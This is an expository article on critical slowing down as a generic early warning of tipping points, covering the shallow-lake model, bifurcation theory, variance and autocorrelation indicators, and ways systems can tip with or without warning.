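# Critical Slowing Down as an Early Warning of Tipping Points

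## Tipping points and the idea of a generic warning

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small further change in conditions or a small disturbance moves a system to a different state. As a system approaches some tipping points, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a phenomenon called critical slowing down. The system's fluctuations then grow larger, and each observation more closely resembles the one before it. Researchers hope to use these changes as early warning signals, which are statistics whose trends are evidence that a tipping point is near.

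If critical slowing down comes from the approach to the threshold, and not from the details of any one system, the same few statistics might provide warning of a collapse in a lake, an ocean current, a market or a population of AI agents, without a detailed model of any of them.

### A lake with two states

Shallow lakes are the standard example. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how such a lake can persist either with clear water and plants covering the bottom, or with few plants and water clouded by algae and suspended sediment.

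The state of the lake is the set of quantities that describes it at a given moment, though for many purposes turbidity (cloudiness) alone is enough. An equilibrium is a state in which the processes that raise turbidity balance those that lower it, and it is stable if the lake returns to it after a small disturbance. The control parameter is the outside condition whose slow change shifts these equilibria, in this case the supply of nutrients, chiefly phosphorus from sewage and farmland.

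Each condition maintains itself. Submerged plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, and shelter zooplankton (tiny animals, many of which eat algae) from fish. The water stays clear, so light reaches the bottom and the plants keep growing. In a turbid lake, too little light gets through for plants to establish themselves. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare sediment, and fish eat so many zooplankton that too few remain to control the algae. A loop in which a change produces more of the same change is called a reinforcing feedback.

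Reinforcing feedback does not by itself give a lake two stable states. It has to be strong enough, and a small model shows what that means. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, write the rate of change of an unwanted quantity x, in this case the nutrients held in the algae that make the water turbid, as

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ).

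Here a is the nutrient load, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r is the strength of recycling within the lake. The function f rises from 0 to 1 around a threshold h, more steeply for larger p. Two stable states are possible only if the largest value of r·f′(x) exceeds b, meaning that the recycling term somewhere rises faster than the loss term. Otherwise the lake responds smoothly to nutrients, even with feedback from recycling.

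With b, r and h set to 1 and p to 8 for illustration, the model at a load of a = 0.5 has a clear equilibrium near x = 0.5 and a turbid one near x = 1.45. An unstable equilibrium lies between them at x = 1, and a lake placed slightly to either side of it moves away. As the load slowly increases, the clear equilibrium rises slowly until, at about a = 0.66, it meets the unstable one and both vanish. Only the turbid state remains, and x climbs to about 1.6. Lowering the load to 0.6 or 0.5 does not clear the lake, because the turbid equilibrium still exists at those loads. The lake clears only when a falls below about 0.39. This pattern, in which conditions must go back further than the point of collapse before the system recovers, is called hysteresis.

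Something similar happened in Lake Veluwe, a Dutch lake with a mean depth of 1.5 metres. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than thirty years of its monitoring data in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. The lake's meadows of stoneworts (large algae that grow on the bottom like plants) disappeared in the late 1960s, at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae declined promptly, but the water stayed cloudy. The stoneworts began to return only around 1990, with phosphorus below 0.10 milligrams per litre. Clear water spread across the whole lake from 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream, which stir up sediment as they feed, from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

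The model roughly matches the shape of the lake's response, but it has the wrong mechanism for this lake. The main obstacle to recovery was sediment that wind and bream kept suspended, rather than the recycling of stored phosphorus. For about a decade, clear water over the stonewort beds also existed alongside turbid water in the deeper parts, which Ibelings and colleagues count as a third stable state. They caution that field data alone cannot prove that alternative stable states exist.

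Other ecologists doubt that such lakes are common. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, a study of algal pigment in shallow lakes, cites a review in which very few of 135 reported freshwater regime shifts met strict criteria. The lake is a good illustration of how a tipping point could work, but weaker evidence that tipping points are widespread.

### The ball in a valley

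Reviews usually illustrate this with a ball in a landscape. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, each valley floor is a stable equilibrium, and the ridge between the valleys is the unstable one. As nutrients rise, the clear-water valley shrinks until it disappears, and the ball rolls into the turbid one. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) uses this picture to explain slowing. After a push, the ball takes longer to return in a shallow valley than in a steep one.

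In this picture, the trigger of a collapse is also distinct from the loss of stability that made it possible. According to the 2001 paper by Scheffer and colleagues, gradual changes on the surrounding farmland had left Florida's Lake Apopka vulnerable well before 1947, when a hurricane wiped out its water plants and probably set off the collapse. If the lake had been more stable, the same storm might have done no lasting harm.

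The picture is misleading if taken literally, though. A real ball has momentum and overshoots the valley floor, whereas x in the lake model moves at a speed that depends only on the slope and stops at the bottom, as a ball would in thick syrup. A landscape also fully describes the motion only when the system has a single variable or a special structure. Predator and prey populations can cycle indefinitely, which a ball rolling downhill cannot do, so *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) combines the landscape with a flux that carries the state around it.

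The more serious problem for early warnings is that the drawing conflates the width of a valley with the steepness of its sides. Width determines how large a push the lake can absorb, while steepness near the floor determines how fast it recovers from a small one, which is all that critical slowing down concerns. The two often decrease together in models, so slow recovery can indicate a narrow valley, but nothing in the picture guarantees this for a real lake. The picture also shows the shape of the valley, whereas people monitoring a lake can see only the ball, the lake's current state, which may hardly move until late.

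### Abrupt change, tipping point, bifurcation

People often use these three terms interchangeably. An abrupt change is a large shift in a recorded quantity over a short time. The shift alone does not identify its cause, since a large enough jump in outside conditions will produce one even in a lake with a single equilibrium.

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small cause has a large effect, because processes within the system keep the change going. In the lake, losing a few more plants clouds the water enough to kill the rest.

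Bifurcation is the mathematical term for a value of the control parameter at which the number or stability of a system's equilibria changes. The two equilibria that meet at a = 0.66 form a fold bifurcation, but other kinds involve no jump, as when a steady population starts to cycle and the cycles are vanishingly small at first.

Researchers disagree about how to use the term "tipping point". In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?*, van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016) report that the oldest uses they found were in studies of racial segregation. They would keep the loose original sense because they find the later mathematical definitions too narrow. Jenkins and Lacoursière are more critical of the term itself. In *A tipping point for tipping points*, they argue that much of the writing about tipping points derives from predator–prey theory and is hard to defend.

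The distinctions matter because the theory of critical slowing down is about bifurcations, while people want warning of abrupt changes. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) draw rapid shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down as three overlapping circles and find examples outside the region where all three meet. For example, random disturbances or conditions that change faster than the system can follow can tip it before it reaches any bifurcation.

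### From return times to generic signals

Ecologists have known since the 1960s that ecosystems might shift suddenly. According to Boettiger and colleagues, they could predict such a shift only with the right model, which required having already observed the transition.

In 1984 the ecologist Christian Wissel argued that a system takes longer to return to equilibrium as it approaches a threshold, and that this return time increases according to a universal law. One could therefore, for example, measure a population's return times at several levels of harvesting and extrapolate to the level at which it would no longer recover, without harvesting that much. His preliminary experiments on rotifers, microscopic aquatic animals, agreed well with the theory.

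Few people followed this up for some time. When Dakos and colleagues searched the literature from 1960 to 2004 for early warnings of tipping points, they found 11 publications, only one of which concerned bifurcations. As late as 2001, Scheffer and his co-authors wrote in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* that early warnings of such shifts were difficult to obtain.

Eight years later, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues published a much more hopeful review in *Nature*. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) proposed that a wide class of systems shows the same symptoms near a threshold. They derived three from critical slowing down: slower recovery from disturbances, higher variance (a measure of the size of the fluctuations) and higher autocorrelation (the resemblance between successive observations). In their simulation of a harvested population, the standard deviation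 of the fluctuations rose from 0.016 far from the threshold to 0.091 near it, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

The review then looked for similar patterns in real systems. It reported rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and rising variance in the brain's electrical activity minutes before an epileptic seizure. The evidence from markets was mixed. Volatility rises before some market events, but a calm can also precede an abrupt change, and traders who discover a predictable pattern tend to eliminate it by profiting from it. The evidence is much stronger in some of these cases than in others, and the review acknowledged that much remained to be tested. Research on the proposal still grew. The search that had found 11 publications before 2004 returned 887 from then to April 2023.

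A generic warning is appealing partly because it is often impossible to build a model good enough to locate the threshold. Ecologists understand the feedbacks in shallow lakes fairly well, but even there the threshold for one lake does not necessarily apply to another. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* used a simulation of nutrients, plants and algae to calculate the critical loads and found that they differ between types of lake. People can learn from experience which conditions are dangerous where many similar transitions have occurred, but Scheffer and colleagues point out in the 2009 review that the climate and the ocean circulation offer little such experience. Hysteresis makes early warning even more important, because a collapse may be far harder to reverse than to avoid.

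According to the review, when there is independent reason to suspect a tipping point, a rising indicator might help researchers judge whether a transition is becoming more likely. The timing would remain hard to predict, not least because a chance disturbance will often tip a system before it reaches the bifurcation.

### Three questions about any warning

Whether a warning signal should exist depends on the mechanism of the transition. A lake that moves gradually towards a fold should recover from disturbances more slowly as it approaches. If a sudden dose of herbicide kills the lake's plants instead, recovery may not slow down beforehand, in which case collecting more data would not provide a warning.

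The available data may not reveal the signal. At Lake Veluwe, phosphorus measurements began in 1969 and chlorophyll measurements in 1971, by which time the stoneworts had gone. These records start too late to show whether the lake was slowing down in the early 1960s. Detection remains difficult even with longer records. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) shows that the error rates of common indicators can be severe even under favourable assumptions.

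Dakos and colleagues found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of the case studies they reviewed. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether detecting the signal predicts a transition. Suppose that variance and autocorrelation have been rising in a clear lake for five years. Its managers need to know how many lakes with a similar rise stayed clear, how many collapsed without one, and whether the warning usually comes early enough for a cut in nutrients to take effect. Studying only lakes that collapsed can reveal transitions that came without warning, but estimating the rate of false alarms requires monitoring lakes that stayed clear as well.

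## Theory: why recovery slows near a bifurcation

In the lake model, the clear state is stable because a small rise in turbidity increases the loss of nutrients more than it increases recycling. The difference between these two increases shrinks as the nutrient load rises, and the clear state vanishes at the load where they are equal. Just below that load, the lake still recovers from a small disturbance, but slowly, because loss exceeds recycling only slightly. The theory makes this argument exact and extends it to the lake's fluctuations.

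### Recovery from a small disturbance

Let dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) combines everything that changes x at a fixed value of the control parameter. At an equilibrium x*, F(x*) = 0. Suppose a disturbance moves the system to x* + u. If u is small, F stays close to its tangent line over that distance, and the disturbance follows

du/dt ≈ λu, where λ = F′(x*).

Mathematicians call this step linearisation. The linearised equation has the solution u(t) = u(0)·exp(λt). If λ is negative, the disturbance dies away, shrinking to about 37 per cent of its original size in a time 1/|λ|, called the return time. If λ is positive, the disturbance grows and the equilibrium is unstable. As a stable system approaches a bifurcation, λ rises towards zero and the return time grows without limit, which is called critical slowing down. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring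 Ecosystem Tipping Points* that, in the valley picture, |λ| is the curvature of the valley floor.

For the lake model, λ = −b + r·f′(x*). With the same illustrative values as before, λ is −0.93 at a nutrient load of 0.5, −0.72 at 0.6 and −0.35 at 0.65, and reaches zero at the fold, at 0.66. Raising the load from 0.5 to 0.6 covers more than 60 per cent of the distance to the fold but reduces the recovery rate by less than a quarter, so most of the slowing occurs close to the fold.

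### The fold

The simplest equation with a fold bifurcation shows why the slowing comes late:

dx/dt = μ − x².

Here μ is the distance to the threshold, and it falls towards zero as conditions worsen. While μ is positive there are two equilibria, at x = √μ and x = −√μ. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x, so the upper equilibrium is stable, with

λ = −2√μ,

and the lower one is unstable. They meet at μ = 0. Below that there is no equilibrium and x falls without limit, whereas in a lake some other process would eventually stop it at the turbid state.

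The square root comes from the shape of the curve. The graph of μ − x² is an arch that crosses zero at the two equilibria. As μ falls to zero, the arch drops and the crossings meet at its top, where the slope is zero. Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its top, so the same square root applies to the lake model close to its fold, even though its equation is different.

Squaring both sides gives λ² = 4μ. Near a fold, a plot of λ² against the control parameter should therefore be a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold, which suggests a way to do the extrapolation that Wissel proposed in 1984. In the lake model, a line through the values of λ² at loads of 0.6 and 0.65 reaches zero at about 0.665, very close to the true threshold of 0.66. A line through the values at 0.5 and 0.6 gives about 0.75, and a manager who relied on that estimate would let the lake collapse.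 The square-root law holds only near the fold, and we can't tell from the law itself how close to the fold the measurements must be.

### Three other bifurcations

An equilibrium can also lose its stability in other ways. The table gives the simplest equation, or normal form, for each. In every case μ is positive before the bifurcation and zero at it.

| Bifurcation | Normal form | Equilibrium | λ | What follows |
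|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = μ − x² | x = √μ | −2√μ | A jump |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = μx − x² | x = μ | −μ | The equilibrium meets another at zero, and they exchange stability |
| Pitchfork | dx/dt = −μx ± x³ | x = 0 | −μ | With −x³, two new stable states grow gradually from the old one; with +x³, a jump |
| Hopf | dr/dt = −μr ± r³, dθ/dt = ω | r = 0 | −μ ± iω | With −r³, small cycles begin; with +r³, a jump |

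Harvesting can produce two of these bifurcations. In the examples that Le Penru and colleagues describe, a harvest proportional to a population's size gradually drives the population to zero through a transcritical bifurcation. If the harvest instead levels off at high abundance, the population can collapse suddenly through a fold bifurcation. A pitchfork bifurcation requires symmetry, as in an upright column that can buckle equally easily to the left or right.

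The Hopf bifurcation requires at least two variables, such as predators and prey. In its normal form, r is the distance from equilibrium and θ is the position around the cycle. A disturbance spirals inwards, so λ is a complex number. The recovery rate depends only on its real part, −μ, which gives the rate at which the spiral shrinks, while ω gives the speed of rotation.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (2011), Kuehn calls the power of μ in λ the recovery exponent. It is 1/2 for the fold and 1 for the other three. When μ falls from 1 to 0.25, the recovery rate halves before a fold but drops to a quarter before the others. Kuehn remarks that people who apply the theory often ignore this difference, though it is nearly obvious mathematically.

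The cubic terms in the table determine whether the system jumps or changes gradually, but linearisation discards them, so they don't affect λ. Recovery therefore slows in the same way before a pitchfork that leads to collapse as before one that leads to a gradual divergence. Slowing indicates that an equilibrium is losing stability, but not how large the resulting change will be. For this reason, Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, caution that the usual indicators may not distinguish the onset of oscillations from a transition to a distant state.

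### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

Usually nobody can disturb a lake on purpose and time its recovery. Weather and other chance events disturb it constantly, however, and the theory treats them as random noise:

du/dt = λu + ση(t).

The term η(t) is white noise, a stream of random pushes, each independent of all earlier ones, and σ is the strength of the noise. The resulting motion is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

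Two effects determine the variance V of u. During a short time dt, the pull towards equilibrium multiplies u by 1 + λdt, and so multiplies V by about 1 + 2λdt. Meanwhile, the noise adds σ²dt. These effects balance when 2λV + σ² = 0, which gives

V = σ²/(2|λ|).

The autocorrelation follows from the recovery equation. After an interval Δt, what remains of the present deviation is exp(λΔt)·u(t), and everything else in the new deviation comes from noise that is independent of u(t). Since the variance is steady, the correlation between observations Δt apart is

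ρ = exp(λΔt).

As λ approaches zero, V grows without limit and ρ approaches 1. The system recovers more slowly, so new disturbances add to the remaining effects of earlier ones, and its state depends more on its recent past. The noise strength σ affects the variance but not the autocorrelation, so stronger disturbances alone would raise V and leave ρ unchanged.

The next table applies the two formulas to the fold, with σ = 0.1 and observations one time unit apart.

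| μ | λ | Variance | Standard deviation | Autocorrelation | Distance to the unstable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.04 | −0.4 | 0.0125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

The autocorrelations depend on the sampling interval. If observations were five time units apart, the first three values would be practically 0, 0.01 and 0.14, and an observer would see almost no warning until very late. The interval has to be short enough to measure the system again while it is still recovering.

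The prediction in the last row is not usable, because at μ = 0.01 the predicted standard deviation, 0.16, is close to the distance to the unstable state, 0.2. The linear formula assumes that the pull towards equilibrium keeps growing with distance, but beyond the unstable state the system moves away from equilibrium. A system with this much noise would probably have tipped before μ fell so low.

Kuehn examined this failure by calculating the full distribution of x for the same noise strength, with a barrier at the unstable state to keep the system from escaping. The variance was almost constant far from the fold and then rose steeply, as the linear theory predicts. Very close to the fold it fell again, because the barrier left less room for fluctuations. With weaker noise, the variance peaked closer to the fold. The artificial barrier is partly responsible for the fall, and Kuehn uses the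 peak mainly to mark where the linear theory has certainly failed.

The risk of escape also changes far more than the indicators do. The system tips when noise carries it over the ridge between the stable and unstable states, whose height is H = (4/3)μ^(3/2). The typical waiting time grows roughly as exp(2H/σ²). Between μ = 0.25 and μ = 0.04, the variance rises by a factor of 2.5, while this exponential factor drops from about 3 × 10¹⁴ to about 8. An escape that was practically impossible at μ = 0.25 is likely within a moderately long record at μ = 0.04.

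A companion paper by Kuehn (2011) extends the variance calculation to other bifurcations. With constant noise, the variance grows as 1/√μ before a fold and as 1/μ before a transcritical, pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses such growth to estimate where the threshold lies. His method fits both a straight line and a power law to the variance as the control parameter changes, and makes a forecast only if the power law fits better. The method requires data on how the control parameter has changed, because the variance has no characteristic scale that would show the remaining distance to the threshold.

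### Why microscopic detail drops out

A real lake has many species and chemical processes, so an equation with one variable may not describe it. With many variables, the slope F′(x*) becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, which shows how a small change in each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink along particular combinations of variables. The dominant eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part, determines the slowest recovery.

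At a fold, only one eigenvalue reaches zero. The others stay clearly negative, so disturbances along their directions soon die away, and the remaining motion takes place along a single slow direction, the critical direction. A small example shows what happens to the detail:

dx/dt = μ − x² + 5y

dy/dt = −10y + x².

The variable y adjusts within about a tenth of a time unit, much faster than x when μ is small. It therefore settles near the value that makes its own rate of change zero, y = x²/10, and follows x from then on. Substituting this value into the first equation gives

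dx/dt ≈ μ − x²/2.

The reduced equation no longer contains y but still has a fold. The recovery rate is now about −1.41√μ instead of −2√μ, so the interaction with y changed the constant but not the square-root dependence on μ. If y had affected x in a more complicated way, the reduced equation would also have contained terms such as x³ or x⁴, but these are negligible compared with x² when x is close to zero.

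Mathematicians call this procedure centre manifold reduction, after the curve or surface on which the slow motion occurs. The centre manifold theorem guarantees that it works near a local bifurcation under fairly general conditions. A Hopf bifurcation leaves two slow variables, because rotation needs two, while the other bifurcations in the table leave one. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* relies on this theorem to focus on the fold, Hopf and transcritical forms, on the grounds that many tipping points in nature and society begin with one of them.

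The warning signals can be called generic because systems approaching a fold each have a slow direction along which the same equation applies, up to a change of units. A lake and an ocean current share this equation as they approach a fold, even if their mechanisms differ.

The reduction leaves a good deal unspecified, however:

- The constant in front of √μ differs between systems, as the example shows, so a recovery rate of 0.4 per year does not correspond to any particular distance from collapse.
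- The threshold can lie at any value of the control parameter. The normal form places it at μ = 0 only because μ measures the distance from it.
- Nothing in the reduction determines the strength of the noise, or whether that strength changes as the system approaches the threshold.

The reduction also makes the choice of measurement important. Suppose an ecologist measures q = αu + βv, where u is the deviation along the critical direction and v is the deviation along a fast one. If independent noise of equal strength acts on each, the variance of q is

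α²σ²/(2|λ₁|) + β²σ²/(2|λ₂|),

and only the first term grows near the bifurcation. Take α = 0.1, β = 1 and λ₂ = −1. As λ₁ goes from −1 to −0.1, the variance along the critical direction increases tenfold, but the variance of q increases by only about 9 per cent. Le Penru and colleagues caution that slowing may be less pronounced in systems with many variables for a similar reason, as the critical direction then accounts for only a small part of the motion.

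### Critical slowing down in physics

Physicists described critical slowing down long before ecologists did. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea to Van Hove's work on magnets near the Curie point, the temperature at which they lose their magnetisation. Landau and Khalatnikov, and later Hohenberg and Halperin, developed the theory, and Wissel applied the idea to systems with only a few variables.

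A magnet loses its magnetisation through a continuous phase transition, in which the magnetisation shrinks gradually to zero as the temperature rises to the Curie point. Near that point, the magnetic directions of atoms fluctuate together over longer and longer distances. The correlation length ξ, which measures this distance, grows without limit as the transition approaches. Larger regions take longer to rearrange themselves, so the relaxation time τ also grows, according to τ ∝ ξᶻ, where the exponent z depends on the type of system. Slowing in a magnet is therefore a collective effect across space, whereas slowing in the fold equation, which has no spatial dimension, comes entirely from a weakening restoring force.

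Ecological collapses are more like discontinuous phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, than continuous ones, because they involve a jump and hysteresis. In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, Hagstrom and Levin (2021) describe it as paradoxical that many critical transitions resemble discontinuous phase transitions, while the proposed warning signals are features of continuous ones.

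Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes try to explain slow recovery near a fold bifurcation through metastable states. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. Ice is then the more stable state, but the liquid is metastable, so a small disturbance does not turn it into ice. In theory, the liquid loses this local stability at a limit called the spinodal, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes identify with the fold. Recovery slows near the spinodal because the valley in the energy landscape that holds the liquid state becomes flat. The valley does not become flat at the ordinary freezing point.

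The same distinction applies to the lake. The turbid valley may become deeper than the clear one at some load where both states exist. Slowing in the clear state would show only that the clear valley was flattening close to the fold, not that the turbid valley had become deeper. In materials, a seed of the new state usually forms by chance and spreads before the material reaches the spinodal, much as noise can tip a lake before it reaches the fold.

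*Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) provides some evidence that discontinuous transitions have detectable precursors. It tests neural networks trained on simulations of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Networks trained on discontinuous transitions performed about as well on new Ising simulations as networks trained on continuous ones. This supports the spinodal argument, though the networks may have picked up patterns other than slowing.

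The comparison with physics also does not cover how long the change takes. Theories of phase transitions mostly concern the state a system eventually reaches, whereas *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that an ecosystem can change slowly even after it has crossed the threshold. In the fold equation, too, if μ = −m for a small positive m, x takes about π/√m time units to pass through the region where the equilibrium used to be. For m = 0.01 that is 31 time units, about six times the return time at μ = 0.01. During this delay, restoring the old conditions quickly could still save the system, a possibility the paper mentions for coral reefs.

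### Skewness, reddening and flickering

Researchers also look for three other changes in a system's fluctuations, each of which has its own explanation.

Skewness, or asymmetry in the distribution of observations, arises before a fold because the pull towards equilibrium is weaker on the side facing the unstable state. If we keep the quadratic term that linearisation discards, a deviation u from the stable state changes at the rate −2√μ·u − u². At μ = 0.04, a deviation of 0.1 away from the unstable state returns at a rate of 0.05, but one of 0.1 towards it returns at only 0.03. Fluctuations therefore reach further in the direction of the coming collapse. Kuehn finds the same kind of asymmetry before a transcritical bifurcation but none before a pitchfork, where the two sides are mirror images.

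Spectral reddening is a shift of the fluctuations towards low frequencies, named after red light, which has the lowest frequency of visible light. For the linear equation with white noise, the power of the fluctuations at angular frequency ω is proportional to σ²/(ω² + λ²). As λ approaches zero, slow fluctuations grow while fast ones hardly change. Between λ = −2 and λ = −0.4, power at the lowest frequencies increases 25-fold. This reddening is the effect on the frequency spectrum of the same slowing that raises the autocorrelation.

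Before a Hopf bifurcation, however, disturbances rotate as they shrink, so power concentrates around the frequency of the coming cycle. Bury and colleagues note that reddening does not occur before such oscillatory transitions. If equal and independent noise acts on the two variables of the normal form, the autocorrelation at lag Δt is exp(−μΔt)·cos(ωΔt). With samples taken every half-cycle, the autocorrelation between successive samples falls towards −1 as the bifurcation approaches, while the variance rises as usual.

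Flickering is a series of brief visits to the alternative state. When two stable states exist under the same conditions and the ridge between them is low, noise can push the system across and later back. A lake, for example, might turn cloudy for a season and then clear again. Flickering does not follow from the linear theory, which assumes the system stays away from the ridge. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists both skewness and flickering among the indicators that do not rely on critical slowing down. Because flickering requires noise strong enough to push the system over the ridge, the system has, in a sense, already tipped once by the time flickering appears.

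### What the derivation assumes

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation depend on four assumptions:

- The control parameter changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, so that λ is nearly constant over several return times. This always fails close enough to a fold, since the return time grows without limit. If μ falls by ε per unit time, Kuehn's analysis places the breakdown at a distance of roughly ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 for ε = 0.001. Faster change can also cause rate-induced tipping, with no bifurcation at all.
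- The noise is small, additive and white. Small noise keeps the system where the tangent line is accurate. For a fold, Kuehn shows that tipping before the bifurcation is very unlikely if σ is far below √ε and very likely if it is far above, so a slower approach requires weaker noise, because the noise has longer to act. Additive noise has the same strength throughout. If its variance shrank in proportion to |λ|, it would cancel the expected rise in V completely. White noise has no memory, whereas disturbances that are themselves autocorrelated, such as spells of warm weather, can raise ρ without any slowing.
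- The system is approaching a local bifurcation, where the equilibrium's own λ goes to zero. A sudden shock can tip a system whose recovery is still fast. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe models in which the valley becomes narrower and steeper before the transition, so that variance and autocorrelation fall.
- The observed quantity includes enough of the critical direction for the slowing to show above the system's other fluctuations.

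## Theory: transitions without warning and warnings without transitions

The four assumptions behind the warning signals can fail independently. Some failures let a system tip without slowing down first, while others make variance and autocorrelation rise in a system that is not going to tip.

### Noise with no bifurcation

Suppose conditions never change. In the fold equation, dx/dt = μ − x², hold μ at 0.25 and add white noise with σ² = 0.1. The stable state stays at x = 0.5, the unstable one at x = −0.5, and λ at −1. Sooner or later a run of pushes in the same direction will carry the system past the unstable state. The mean time until this happens is approximately

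(π/√μ)·exp(8μ^(3/2)/(3σ²)),

which is about 176 time units here. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, use the same approximation, known as Kramers' time, for the case μ = 1.

Before the system escapes, the linear theory predicts a constant variance of 0.05 and a constant autocorrelation of 0.37 between observations one time unit apart. The chance of escape in any ten time units is about 5.5 per cent, however long the system has already survived. More data would not help predict this noise-induced tipping, because there is no trend to detect beforehand.

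A system that tips purely by chance can appear to have slowed down first, because it has usually made a large and lasting excursion towards the ridge just before it escapes. Someone who examines only records that end in a jump will find many such excursions. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that tipped by chance produced more false alarms for this reason.

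A change in the noise can still be a useful warning. If σ² doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the mean escape time falls from about 4,900 time units to 176. The variance also doubles, but the autocorrelation stays the same. Ritchie and Sieber report Ditlevsen and Johnsen's argument that only a rise in both indicators is sufficient evidence of an approaching fold. Requiring both helps avoid mistaking stronger noise for slowing, but anyone who used this rule as a general test of danger would miss this increase in risk.

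Even when a fold is approaching, noise limits how much warning is possible. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, point out that measuring the indicators requires a record of a certain length, while the expected time to escape shrinks as the threshold gets closer.

### Sudden shocks

A single large disturbance can also tip a system. At μ = 0.25, any push of more than 1 towards the unstable state is enough, and the earlier fluctuations need not contain any warning of it. Hastings and colleagues give the example of the asteroid impact about 65 million years ago.

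Recovery rates matter more when shocks come in quick succession. At μ = 0.25, a single push of 0.6 is too small to tip the system. But if a second push of the same size comes half a time unit later, the system has only partly recovered, and the push moves it past the unstable state. If the second push comes five time units later, the system has almost fully recovered and does not tip. Slow recovery would therefore indicate vulnerability to a series of shocks, such as storms, even though it could not predict any one of them.

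In "fat-tailed" noise, most disturbances are small but a few are enormous. Hastings and colleagues treat tipping by such noise as a separate mechanism because the system crosses the ridge in one jump instead of climbing it, so the distance to the ridge matters more than its height. They also describe systems that cycle, such as predators and prey, in which a disturbance may cause a collapse at one point in the cycle and have little effect at another.

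### Change that is too fast

A change in conditions can tip a system if it happens too quickly, even when no equilibrium loses its stability. Ritchie and Sieber give the example of a peat soil model. The soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature, but warming faster than a critical rate sets off a burst of carbon release, sometimes called the compost bomb.

A simple equation shows how this rate-induced tipping works:

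dx/dt = (x + rt)² − μ.

At any frozen moment t, the stable equilibrium is at x = −rt − √μ, and its recovery rate is given by λ = −2√μ, whatever the value of t. In the valley picture, the whole valley moves sideways at speed r without changing shape. To see whether the system keeps up, let y = x + rt, which is the system's position relative to the moving valley. Then

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

This is a fold with μ − r in place of μ. If r is below μ, the system follows the valley floor at a fixed distance. If r is above μ, no fixed distance is possible, and the system falls further behind until it crosses the ridge.

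Whether there is a warning depends on how the speed r changes. With μ = 0.25 as before, if r rises slowly from 0 to 0.16 and then to 0.24, the recovery rate in the moving frame falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.2. An observer who subtracts the system's steady drift from the record would see ordinary critical slowing down, although λ for the frozen system stays at −1 throughout. If r instead jumps from 0 to 0.3, there is no slowing before the jump. The system then takes about 10 time units to cross the ridge, and it would still recover if the change stopped before then.

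Ritchie and Sieber studied an intermediate case, in which the valley speeds up and then comes to rest. They kept the maximum speed slightly below the critical value, so the system would tip only with the help of noise, which happened in roughly 36 per cent of cases. The autocorrelation had barely begun to rise when the valley was moving fastest, and the variance rose later. Escape was most likely about 1.5 time units after the valley's speed peaked, so both indicators rose before most of the tipping.

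This warning would be hard to use. The 1.5 time units are only about three of the system's original return times, and Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution, which is like watching many copies of the system at once. Someone monitoring a single record would have to estimate the indicators from very few independent fluctuations. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) also finds rising variance and autocorrelation before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, but whether these increases count as early depends on how one dates the tipping.

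### When one collapse drives another

A slow change in outside conditions can cause fast changes within a chain of systems. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, simulate an upstream system that affects a downstream system whose dynamics are 20 times faster. Each system has two stable states and can tip through a fold bifurcation. Outside conditions act only on the upstream system.

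In one version, the influence on the downstream system changes in proportion to the upstream state. Indicators measured downstream then have some ability to predict whether the downstream system will tip, though less than the same indicators have upstream. In the other version, the upstream system influences the downstream one only while moving between its own two states. The downstream system is therefore unaffected until the upstream collapse is under way, and then it tips before that collapse finishes. Predictions from the downstream record were no better than guesses, even though the downstream system still tipped through a fold.

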